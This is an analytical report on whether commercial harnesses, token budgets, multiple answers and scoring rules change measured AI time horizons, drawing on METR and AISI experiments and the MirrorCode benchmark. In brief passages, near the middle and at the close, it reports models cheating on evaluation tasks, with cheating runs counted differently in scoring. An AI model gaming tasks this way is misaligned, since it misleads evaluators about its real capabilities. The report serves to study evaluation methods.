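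Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR overstates 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. If Opus 4.5's 80% horizon were ten times shorter, the rise in success rate from 50% to 60% would multiply its 50% horizon by almost four. An error this large looks unlikely for the strongest AIs. One of Nguyen and Fithian's statistical models allows for varying difficulty, and its curves for those AIs are still nearly the same as the straight-line fit's. The alternative curves METR tried in March mostly raised recent AIs' 80% horizons.

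### Uncertainty in the human times

METR's calculation treats each task's human time as exact, although some are only estimates. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carries this uncertainty through to the results. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

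An error of this last kind matters much less for comparing harnesses. If every recorded time were 2.3 times too long, both horizons would be too long by the same factor. Their ratio, and therefore the multiplier, would still be correct.

An error in the recorded task times does not cancel out if it grows with task length. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the recorded times too short for long tasks compared with short ones. If people of ordinary skill needed twice the recorded time for tasks near Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, and the times near its 80% horizon were right, the multiplier for a rise from 50% to 60% would be about 2.4 instead of 2.

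Random errors have the opposite effect. METR estimated in March that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Noise of this size lowers 80% horizons and raises the 50% horizons of the strongest models, so the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is too large. METR's rough correction for Opus 4.6 reduces the implied multiplier from about 2.0 to 1.7, though METR warns against relying on the exact numbers.

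### When the conversion is reasonable

The conversion is safest when both harnesses run on METR's tasks, or on similar tasks with known human times, when success is near 50% on tasks near the model's horizon, and when that horizon is well inside the range of tested lengths. An experimenter can check that the shift is equal across task lengths by grouping the tasks by length and comparing the gain in log-odds in each group. If the gains are similar, a rise in success rate from 50% to 60% lengthens the horizon by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2 for the models above. If the gains differ, refitting the curve for each harness is better than using the formula. The table shows that a refitted horizon can still mislead, so experimenters should also report the success rates at each length.

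The groups need enough separate tasks, because extra runs of the same task add little information. Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI's runs on a given task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. A ten-point gain on 30 tasks may therefore come from three tasks that the agent used to fail every time and now completes.

A single overall score from another benchmark is not enough to calculate a change in horizon, because the slope may be different there. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons calculated from SWE-bench Verified, a set of open-source software repairs, doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. Over a year, those rates would multiply horizons by about 37 and 6. Kwa and colleagues suggest that SWE-bench's time estimates may be too low for its easier tasks, which would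 exaggerate the growth.

On some benchmarks, task length may not predict success. METR's January note mentions SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance jobs, where OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. If price roughly tracks working time, β is close to zero on that benchmark, and δ/β has no useful value however much the harness helps.

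## Experiments that swap the harness on METR's time-horizon tasks

METR has run at least five models in Claude Code or Codex and compared the results with its own scaffolds. None of the models did clearly better in the commercial harness, and one appeared to do much worse. These comparisons are the most direct evidence of how a harness affects time horizons, because the model stays the same and METR tries to keep the tasks and scoring the same. But they are too noisy to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

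### The February 2026 comparison

METR published the most careful of these swaps in February 2026. It had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, and it then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. These runs used METR's new task suite and more recent versions of the products than its earlier trials had. Each model had the same token budget in both harnesses, 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5, and METR changed the products only slightly.

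METR compared the horizons by bootstrap sampling, which estimates how much a result depends on the particular tasks in the suite. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant. METR concluded that using the commercial harnesses "doesn't make a huge difference" to the time horizons of these two models.

### What the bootstrap percentages mean

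A different but equally reasonable set of tasks would have given somewhat different horizons. METR cannot easily build hundreds of new suites to measure that variation, so it makes imitation suites from the results it already has. A program draws tasks at random from the real suite, with replacement, until the imitation is the same size, so some tasks appear two or three times and others not at all. The program then fits a curve for each harness to the imitation suite, records which harness has the longer horizon, and repeats the whole process many times. METR's usual version draws whole families of related tasks first, then tasks within each family, then runs of each task, so that ten similar tasks do not count as ten independent pieces of evidence.

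A simplified example shows where the percentages come from. Suppose Triframe and Codex each attempt 100 unrelated tasks once, and the harness that completes more tasks wins. They get the same result on 79 tasks, which therefore cannot favour either harness. Triframe alone completes 13 of the other 21, and Codex alone completes 8. Codex would then win about 14% of bootstrap samples, if ties count as half a win each. A split of 10.5 to 10.5 would give 50%, and Codex would need to lead by about 15 to 6 for the difference to be significant. (These numbers are invented, and METR compares fitted horizons instead of totals.)

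By the usual 5% standard, a difference is significant if one harness wins in at least 97.5% of samples. Claude Code's 50.7% is about as far from that threshold as possible. This means the two measured horizons for Opus 4.5 were nearly the same, but it doesn't show how precise they were, because an experiment with ten tasks could produce the same percentage as one with ten thousand.

With GPT-5, Triframe beat Codex in about 85% of samples, which is weak evidence that Codex was worse. If the two harnesses were equal, about 29% of experiments would still produce a split at least this uneven in one direction or the other.

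### Whether the products had a fair trial

METR looked for ways its set-up might have held the products back, such as the token budget. When it repeated the test of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with 32 million tokens, the preliminary horizon barely changed.

The repeat is better evidence than the curve of scores at smaller budgets, because METR's agents can see how many tokens they have left. An agent with a larger budget may therefore work differently from the start, which a curve drawn from 8-million-token runs cannot show. METR reports no similar repeat for GPT-5 in Codex, though that model already had twice Opus 4.5's original budget.

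Technical faults were another possible reason. METR rescored correct answers that had been failed for stray spaces or line breaks, but it looked for wrongly failed runs only where the products had done badly. This favoured the products, yet they still came out no better. However, METR's scaffolds had already been through its normal evaluation process, in which it fixes spurious failures, while its wrappers for the products still had minor flaws.

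The mistakes METR saw in the transcripts suggest further improvements, but the gain is hard to estimate. METR does not say how often GPT-5 failed in Codex because it addressed an absent user, or how often Opus 4.5 failed in Claude Code because it stuck to a poor plan and wasted limited queries. METR also does not report a similar search for tasks on which ReAct or Triframe did badly, so Opus 4.5's mistakes may come from the model and occur in any harness.

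Talking to an absent user is more clearly connected to the product's design, since OpenAI built it mainly for conversations with a user. It may also be the easiest problem to fix, by adding prompts. But an evaluator who changes the prompts is testing a modified product, so the result would reflect more of what the model can do and less of what a customer gets.

METR may have made the comparison harder for the products by testing each against the METR scaffold that had seemed to suit the model better in preliminary measurements. Part of that scaffold's lead over the other may have been luck, which would slightly favour METR's side. If each model does work better in its chosen scaffold, even two fairly plain scaffolds can differ in how well they suit a model, and running both models in the same one would have put one of them at a disadvantage. METR does not report the size of the difference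 for either model. It also tested only one model from each company, so the results cannot show whether the same scaffold suits that company's models in general.

### Earlier trials, and one large loss

METR had tried commercial harnesses several times before. In April 2025, it ran initial experiments with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Claude Code, then a preview product, and it later tried Claude Opus 4 in Claude Code. It saw no major improvement over its own scaffolds in either case, but it describes these trials only in a footnote, without reporting time horizons or details of the set-up.

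METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before OpenAI released it in November 2025. In METR's main scaffold, the model had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR estimated that the model's horizon in Codex was less than an hour. METR also tried a simple scaffold with automatic context compaction, which appeared to do better than Codex but worse than the main scaffold.

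This result is surprising because OpenAI made GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for use in Codex. If tuning a model and a harness together gave a large advantage on METR's tasks, this model would probably have shown it. METR suspects that Codex suits slightly different workflows from those the tasks require. METR had also spent much less time refining its compaction scaffold than its main one, so the compaction scaffold's poor result is weak evidence against compaction in general.

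Infrastructure problems prevented METR from using exactly the same tasks for these extra runs. METR considered the two task sets reasonably comparable but called the findings preliminary. Its main horizon estimate was at least 2.7 times the Codex estimate, a gap that a small difference between the task sets would probably not explain. By comparison, removing seven problematic tasks raised the main estimate by 28%, and counting cheating runs as successes raised it by about 38%.

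A fault in the Codex set-up could still explain much of the gap, and METR had little time to find one. OpenAI told METR on 12 November that a bug might have affected the model it was testing and that it should ideally repeat its evaluations. METR shared a preliminary report with OpenAI two days later. The later comparison, which used GPT-5 and a newer version of Codex, found only weak signs that Codex did worse. The model, the tasks and the Codex version all differed between the two comparisons, so it is unclear why the loss was so much larger in November.

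Token use is also difficult to compare between harnesses. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens in the main scaffold, the most it had given any model at the time. The interface METR used for this model could not return several candidate replies to one request, so the scaffold used more tokens per action, presumably because it had to resend the same text for each candidate. The larger budget therefore did not let the agent do proportionally more work, and METR saw only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens.

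| Model | Commercial harness | METR's finding | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Code | No major improvement | Initial experiment, no figures |
| Claude Opus 4 | Claude Code | No major improvement | No figures |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Codex | Under 1 hour, against 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's scaffold | Different task set, preliminary |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | Product ahead in 50.7% of bootstrap samples | Wide uncertainty |
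| GPT-5 | Codex | Product ahead in 14.5% of bootstrap samples | Wide uncertainty; not the version tuned for Codex |

The agreement across the five trials is some evidence against a large benefit from commercial harnesses. If these harnesses usually doubled a model's horizon, METR would probably have seen a large gain in at least one trial. But the trials are not independent, because they share many tasks and METR adapted each product to run without a user. A problem common to those adaptations could have hidden a real advantage in every trial.

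### The dispute over METR's scaffolds

METR's critics expect commercial agent harnesses to do better at software engineering than METR's evaluation scaffolds because of the work that has gone into the commercial products. If the critics are right, METR's chart has understated the abilities of the best available agents ever since those products came out.

Some critics also argue from programmers' experience. Many programmers felt that coding agents became far more useful during 2025 and gave much of the credit to the harnesses. The November release of Opus 4.5, together with a major update to Claude Code, seemed to many of them like a sudden improvement. A chart that shows only models in METR's scaffolds might miss part of that improvement.

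The November releases changed the model and the product together, so programmers could not tell which caused the improvement they noticed. METR's comparison tests almost exactly this case. If Claude Code had contributed most of the improvement, and the improvement was the kind that METR's tasks measure, Opus 4.5 should have done clearly worse in ReAct than in Claude Code. It did about equally well in both, which favours the model as the explanation, although the product may also have helped in ways the tasks do not capture.

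Some critics also wrongly assumed that METR had never tested commercial agent harnesses. Under the procedure on its measurements page, METR could use one for a published horizon if it did clearly better on the development tasks.

METR's reply also gives reasons the products might not beat its scaffolds. People mostly use the products interactively and often check on the work, while METR's agents get no human input. Real tasks also probably differ somewhat from those in the suite. These reasons support METR's case that its scaffolds are adequate for its own tasks, but critics can still make the narrower claim that those tasks reveal little of what the products do well.

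According to METR's summary, OpenAI said it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to drastically improve GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's performance. METR did not verify this independently. If the statement is true, it supports METR's figure, because OpenAI was not withholding a harness that it knew would produce a far higher one. The statement does not cover moderate improvements or techniques that OpenAI had not yet found.

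METR also disputes the assumption that real-world performance exceeds its measurements. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, it treats horizons as rough upper bounds on what agents can do in practice, noting that earlier agents could complete many hour-long coding tasks but made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. But this reply is about messy work in general, and a better harness could still improve performance on such work, even if the result stayed below the benchmark.

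According to Newsroom America, METR's original plot showed horizons doubling every four months. At that rate, if a product doubled every model's horizon, the chart would be about four months behind, but the growth rate would be the same. The chart would understate the growth rate only if the product's advantage increased over time. For example, if the advantage rose from nothing to a factor of two over a year, horizons in the product would grow 16-fold instead of eightfold, doubling every three months instead of every four.

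### How large an effect METR could have missed

The text of METR's note gives the bootstrap percentages but not how large a difference could go undetected. The confidence intervals of single horizons allow a rough estimate. The calculation uses logarithms because the uncertainty is closer to symmetric when expressed as a ratio.

A 95% interval spans about 3.92 standard errors, so the standard error of one log horizon is:

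s = ln(upper limit / lower limit) / 3.92

For Opus 4.5, whose original interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, s is about 0.62. For GPT-5, using the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max interval as a stand-in gives about 0.39.

If the errors in the two harnesses' horizons were independent, comparing them would be even less precise than measuring one. In fact, they should partly cancel out. METR says that errors in different measurements are highly correlated, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. A suite that happens to contain several tasks Opus 4.5 finds easy will raise its horizon in both harnesses. If ρ is the correlation between the errors, the standard error of the difference is:

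σ = s√(2(1 − ρ))

METR does not give ρ for its harness comparison, so the table shows results for several possible values, assuming the errors in the log horizons are roughly normally distributed. The middle columns give the upper end of the 95% interval for the gain from the product. The last column gives the true gain Claude Code would need for METR to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference.

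| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Largest gain for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | Largest gain for GPT-5 in Codex | True gain needed for an 80% chance of detection with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 times | 1.7 times | 11 times |
| 0.5 | 3.4 times | 1.4 times | 5.6 times |
| 0.8 | 2.2 times | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| 0.9 | 1.7 times | 1.2 times | 2.2 times |

The last two rows are probably the most realistic, because many of the same tasks should be easy or hard for a model in either harness. The intervals behind the table come from METR's older task suite. The newer suite has more long tasks, so the real uncertainty was probably smaller.

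Even so, the comparison could easily have missed a 50% gain in Opus 4.5's time horizon, and possibly a doubling. On the curve for Opus 4.5, a horizon 2.2 times as long corresponds to a rise in success rate from 50% to about 61% on tasks near the original horizon, which would matter to a customer with many such tasks. METR's conclusion that there was no huge difference is therefore reasonable, but the evidence doesn't show that the harness makes no difference.

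The evidence against a large gain from Codex is stronger, because GPT-5's measured horizon was shorter in Codex than in Triframe. No row's interval includes a doubling. With a correlation of 0.8, the best estimate is that Codex shortened the horizon by about 23%, with an interval from a 53% loss to a 25% gain. With a loss of that size, an evaluator who chose Codex as the standard harness would make GPT-5 look weaker than it is.

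METR doubts that GPT-5-Codex, the version tuned for the product, would more than double the horizon, but it did not run that model in this comparison. A gain well short of a doubling would still reverse the result for Codex.

The calculation covers only random variation in tasks and runs. If the wrapper around Claude Code halved the agent's horizon, for instance, it would hide a real doubling, and adding tasks would not reveal the problem. One way to check would be to have the product's developer set it up and compare the results with those from METR's version.

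Adding tasks would reduce the random error, but halving the standard error would take about four times as many independent tasks near the model's horizon. METR could also publish a confidence interval for the difference between the harnesses, so that readers could tell whether the difference is close to zero or was measured too imprecisely to detect.

### Newer models

METR expected that the harness would not make a huge difference for other recent models and planned to keep checking as new ones came out. Its February comparison does not show whether this holds for models released later in 2026, and there are reasons to think the effect could grow or shrink.

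Developers can train newer models on work done in their own products. Such a model may learn when to start a subagent and how to write a summary it can use later, and those habits might not carry over to a plain loop. The product's advantage would then grow with each generation. But a more capable model may also need less help from the harness. If it keeps a good notes file without being told to, a prompt about to-do lists adds little. The result for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is some evidence against a large advantage from training a model for a product, but it is one preliminary comparison with different tasks.

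An agent can often finish a five-hour task without losing much of its record of earlier work, but a task that takes a person several weeks may require many compactions. A product that handles compaction well could have a small advantage on the tasks METR used in February and a large one on much longer tasks.

The February suite is poorly suited to detecting an effect of context management. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, attributes the wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 to the model's success on some of the suite's hardest tasks. He quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". With an interval that wide, a harness swap using Opus 4.6 would have about as much trouble detecting a doubling of the time horizon as the one using Opus 4.5. METR calls the suite's measurements unreliable above 16 hours,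 so a comparison using models above that level would need harder tasks. The much longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues use in METR's November update would be better suited to detecting the effect.

### Work with a person involved

The result carries over even less well to interactive work. A commercial harness can show a user what the agent is changing, let the user interrupt, and make mistakes easy to undo, but these features don't affect a run that nobody is watching. Experienced users may also give different parts of a job to different models and organise their code so agents can work on it easily. Two harnesses with the same autonomous horizon could therefore save a user very different amounts of time.

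A newer METR pilot suggests a way to measure this. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people worked with an AI model to make a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant to Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, and allowed eight hours of active human time. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

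The pilot compared models, so it does not show whether the harness matters in interactive work. It also used a single task, and a speed-up of 1.8 times does not mean a horizon 1.8 times as long. But the same design would work for a harness swap, with half of the participants using Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and the other half using it in a plain loop with a basic chat window. Measuring active human time would capture the time saved by a harness that lets people leave the agent alone for an hour, as well as by one that helps them catch its mistakes early.

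## Experiments on token budgets, repeated attempts and scoring rules

METR gave each model the same token budget in both harnesses, so its comparisons cannot show how much the budget matters. Other experiments used a single harness and varied how long the agent could work, how many answers it could give, or which answers counted as correct. Some of these changes affected measured performance far more than switching harnesses did in METR's comparisons.

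### The AI Security Institute's set-up

The widest-ranging of these experiments comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, published in June, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks, all in one plain ReAct-style scaffold. The models were three generations each of Anthropic's Opus series and OpenAI's GPT-5 series, released between May 2025 and March 2026. The study also includes AISI's earlier results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, which brings the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

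Two of the five main benchmarks involve software. In SWE-Bench Pro, models make changes to real codebases, and in TerminalBench, they complete tasks on a command line. FrontierMath contains expert-level mathematics problems, Humanity's Last Exam contains specialist questions from many disciplines, and HealthBench contains medical conversations that a language model scores against doctors' criteria.

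Each run on these benchmarks had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, while the cybersecurity runs had 50 or 100 million. In every run, the scaffold compacted the record whenever it passed 130,000 tokens, so the study cannot isolate the effect of compaction.

The agent could also answer up to 999 times in one run. After each answer, the scaffold prompted it to refine that answer or try a substantially different approach. Each model attempted every task five times without feedback and five times with oracle feedback. Without feedback, the agent saw only a message that its answer had been saved. With oracle feedback, the scaffold reported whether each answer was correct and ended the run at the first fully correct one. To prevent endless repetition, the scaffold stopped a run when a judge model found three or more consecutive answers equivalent.

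### The cumulative success curve

McFadyen and colleagues plot success against the number of tokens used. For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, the height of the curve at t tokens is:

S(t) = (number of runs with a correct answer within t tokens) / (total number of runs)

Suppose an agent attempts the theatre's booking repair five times, with 10 million tokens for each run and no feedback. (The results are invented.)

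| Run | Answers, in order | Tokens used at the first correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct at 0.8 million tokens | 0.8 million |
| 2 | Wrong at 1 million, correct at 3 million | 3 million |
| 3 | Correct at 2 million, wrong at 4 million | 2 million |
| 4 | Wrong at 2 million, wrong at 5 million, correct at 9 million | 9 million |
| 5 | Wrong at 3 million | None |

The curve reaches 20% after 1 million tokens, 40% after 2 million, 60% after 3 million and 80% after 9 million. An evaluator who set the limit at 5 million would report 60% and could not know that run 4 would later succeed. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the score is a lower bound on what the agent can do under those rules.

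The same five runs also get different scores under different rules. Only runs 1 and 3 were right the first time, so counting first answers gives 40%. Counting last answers gives 60%, which excludes run 3 because it repaired the system and then broke it again. The cumulative curve credits any correct answer, so it counts run 3 as a success and can never fall. It therefore cannot show that working longer made an agent's final answer worse.

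### Gains from larger budgets

To judge whether ordinary evaluations stop too early, McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at each benchmark's typical published budget with scores at the larger budget they set. The table shows the average gain across models and its spread, next to the gains from resubmission. Gains are in percentage points, except for HealthBench's gain from a larger budget, which is in that benchmark's own points.

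| Benchmark | Typical budget and tested budget, in tokens | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from resubmission, no feedback | Gain from resubmission, oracle feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million, 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million, 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million, 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000, 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 9.3 | 25.2 |
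| HealthBench | 16,000, 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 12.7 | 15.7 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are tiny, but the starting budgets were already large, because the table uses the top of a wide range of published budgets. AISI's follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two benchmarks by about 25%. Larger budgets therefore help with software work too, though most of the benefit on tasks like these comes before 10 million tokens. By that standard, METR's budgets of 8 and 16 million tokens look reasonable, at least for tasks of similar length.

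On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread in gains across models is almost as large as the average gain, so some models gained far more than others. The FrontierMath figure also comes from only 12 problems, so an 11.7-point gain is about 1.4 more problems solved per attempt at the whole set.

A curve can be flat because the agent stopped before using all its tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath and HealthBench, between 92% and 100% of unsolved runs ended because the model kept giving equivalent answers. Those runs had tokens left, so raising the limit could not have helped them. A harness that pushed the model to try a new approach might have made use of the remaining tokens. McFadyen and colleagues similarly describe weak gains as a property of their protocol and not necessarily of the tasks.

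The results are quite different in cybersecurity. One of the two cybersecurity benchmarks consists of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. All ten models tested on it were still improving at 50 million tokens. The other is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

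### Further answers and feedback

Allowing more than one answer raised the share of runs with a correct answer on every benchmark. Averaged over both feedback conditions, the increase from the first answer to the last one allowed was 17.3 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, 14.2 on HealthBench, 10.4 on TerminalBench and 6.4 on FrontierMath.

On SWE-Bench Pro, allowing resubmission can add 14 points while a larger token budget adds 0.3, because the useful retries come early. Three or four answers were enough to get 90% of the gain, and they mostly fit within the typical budget. Two evaluators with the same token limit could therefore report quite different scores if only one allowed a second answer.

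The published gains imply that, without feedback, models solved about 53% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks with their first answer and about 66% with at least one of their answers. If the log-odds of success rose by the same amount on METR's tasks, whatever their length, the time horizon would be about 1.9 times as long on GPT-5's curve and 2.5 times as long on Claude Opus 4.5's. These estimates are rough, because SWE-Bench Pro has different tasks and the gain may vary with length. Even so, METR's comparison of Claude Code with ReAct could have missed a gain at the lower end of that range.

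Oracle feedback had its largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam, where it raised the gain from resubmission from 9.3 to 25.2 points. The models had no tools on this benchmark, so without feedback they could only reconsider their own reasoning. Feedback let them rule out wrong answers, and they kept improving for about 13 answers. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions beforehand because an agent could have solved them by guessing repeatedly.

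On SWE-Bench Pro, the effect of feedback was smaller but still statistically significant. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether the agent eventually succeeded. A likely reason is that an agent with a command line can already run code and see errors, so it often learns little more from being told that its answer is wrong. Feedback did shorten the search on TerminalBench. Agents with feedback reached 90% of their gain by the fifth answer, compared with the fourteenth for agents without it.

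These gains depend on the rule that any correct answer counts. In a secondary analysis of the runs without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues credited only the first or last answer, which they consider closer to real use. Scores fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. They report no fall on SWE-Bench Pro, which they attribute to models keeping a correct answer once they found it. That explanation can only apply to scoring the last answer, since scoring the first would remove the 12.7-point gain in the table.

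In a small pilot, a language model that picked the best of several answers recovered much of the lost score on some benchmarks. A harness with a good selector might therefore give users part of the gain shown in the cumulative curve, even without the answer key.

### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator can also divide the same tokens among several independent runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run at each benchmark's full token limit with ten runs at a tenth of that limit. On SWE-Bench Pro, this meant one run of 30 million tokens against ten of 3 million. They counted a task as solved if any run produced a correct answer.

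Ten short runs did better on average on every benchmark, but the gains varied widely. The share of tasks solved rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench (where an answer counted as a success if it beat the study's median score). It rose from 66% to 72% on TerminalBench, and by only about three percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath.

The advantage also depends on the total budget. Splitting the budget across attempts was already worthwhile at about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but on SWE-Bench Pro it became worthwhile only between 23 and 30 million tokens. An agent that has to read a codebase, change it and test the change cannot do much with a tenth of a small budget. Long time-horizon tasks have the same structure, so an evaluator with limited tokens would probably learn more from a few full-length runs than from many short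 ones.

Newer models benefited less from splitting the token budget across several attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all solved more with one long run than with ten short ones. Much of the benefit of a fresh attempt is that it lets a model escape a bad start, and these models seem better able to notice and correct a bad start within a run.

### Why a fixed budget hides more of a newer model's ability

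Suppose an agent uses 2 million tokens for every hour a task takes a human, and the evaluator allows 8 million per task. The agent can then finish tasks of up to four hours. This limit barely affects an older model that fails most tasks longer than an hour. But a newer model that could complete ten-hour tasks runs out of tokens on all of them. Its measured horizon is then four hours at most, so the evaluator sees a fourfold improvement when the real one is tenfold.

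Real agents show a looser version of this pattern. For each of 211 METR tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks, AISI identified the fewest tokens any observed agent had needed, and found that this minimum rises with the time a person takes to do the task. It describes the relationship as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times the tokens. Its examples rise faster than that, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for an hour and billions for a week, so the rate of increase is less certain than the increase itself.

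Older models also made poor use of extra tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, notes that these models struggled to keep track of their progress and recover from failures, so a larger budget mostly increased the cost. From November 2025, new models began to productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

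McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solve harder tasks, and do so more consistently. Newer models also gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens on TerminalBench, FrontierMath and the capture-the-flag tasks, but there was little sign of this on the other three benchmarks they analysed this way. However, newer models also start to succeed at smaller budgets and often use fewer tokens on tasks they can solve. As models improve, a fixed budget therefore becomes more generous for an old set of tasks, but it cuts off more of the hard tasks that only newer models can reach.

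AISI has directly measured how token budgets affect time horizons in cybersecurity. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so a horizon that doubles every four months at the smaller budget would double every two and a half months at the larger one. A fixed token budget can therefore slow the measured trend as well as shorten each horizon.

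Lyptus Research measured a time horizon of 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex with a budget of 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Each doubling of the budget multiplied the horizon by about 1.7, similar to the factor of about 1.6 in AISI's test.

The 14-hour figure is the less reliable of the two. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the suite's longest task was 12 hours long and that only six tasks were eight hours or longer, so a 14-hour horizon depends on extending the curve beyond the data. AISI said it kept the limit of 2.5 million tokens, despite knowing that it understates what models can do, because the newest models succeeded too often without a limit for it to calculate a horizon, and because a constant limit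 lets it compare models over time. This makes sense for ranking models under one set of conditions, but the result is not an estimate of the longest task a well-funded user could complete.

### METR's 2-million-token limit and MirrorCode

In the spring of 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 2 million tokens per run. It had chosen that limit as "high enough to not be a bottleneck", since agents' scores levelled off well before it. That April, a METR staff member still mostly expected that more tokens would not meaningfully improve performance, but added that the choice might be out of date. That expectation fits AISI's finding that models from before November 2025 gained less from large budgets.

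METR has since raised its limits, which seem adequate for the models of late 2025, because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Opus 4.5 gained little from larger budgets in its tests. In March, AISI acknowledged METR's results as a sign that its own cyber findings may not hold for all software tasks. The two fields could differ because hacking puzzles reward a long search, in which the agent tries one possible weakness after another, and success is obvious.

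A different kind of software task can require a much larger budget. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI developed with METR and released in June 2026, the agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. It may run the original program on any input, read its documentation and compare outputs. A single run of one of the largest tasks took 19 days of uninterrupted work and cost $2,600. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) contrasts this with existing software benchmarks, many of which allow about $1 to $10 per task and runs of a few minutes or hours.

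MirrorCode's current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens per attempt, 5,000 times METR's limit for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its seven-day time limit would have cut off the 19-day run. The experiments in the benchmark's paper had no time limit and a budget of 1 billion tokens for all but the large programs.

The best-known success is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, while Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which Epoch AI treats as nearly perfect but not strictly a solution.

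Epoch AI got this result with a simple ReAct agent that had compaction, a text editor and a tool for running some of the tests. Opus 4.7 could therefore complete weeks of human work without Claude Code, given a suitable task, a way to check its progress and a setup that let it keep working. Epoch AI did not run the same tasks in a commercial harness, so the model might still have finished sooner or solved more of them with a better one.

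A large budget was not enough to solve the hardest programs. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode* reports that every model failed every task in the large category, although models that fail a MirrorCode task typically still pass at least 90% of the program's tests. Opus 4.7 had the highest overall solve rate, at 56%.

MirrorCode's tasks are also unusually favourable to an agent. The agent can check its work against the original program's exact output for any input it chooses, which is possible in few real projects. The models may also have seen the programs' source code in training, though Epoch AI found successes on programs that showed no sign of memorisation. In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a post on LessWrong, a METR researcher conceded that MirrorCode's tasks turned out not to be very representative of those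 already in METR's suite. The gotree result therefore shows that a plain harness can sustain weeks-long work under good conditions, but it does not establish a weeks-long time horizon.

### How the treatment of cheating changed one horizon

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that changing only the scoring rule can greatly change a measured time horizon. Under METR's usual rule, which counts runs with cheating as failures, the model's 50% horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR excluded those runs, the estimate rose to 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours.

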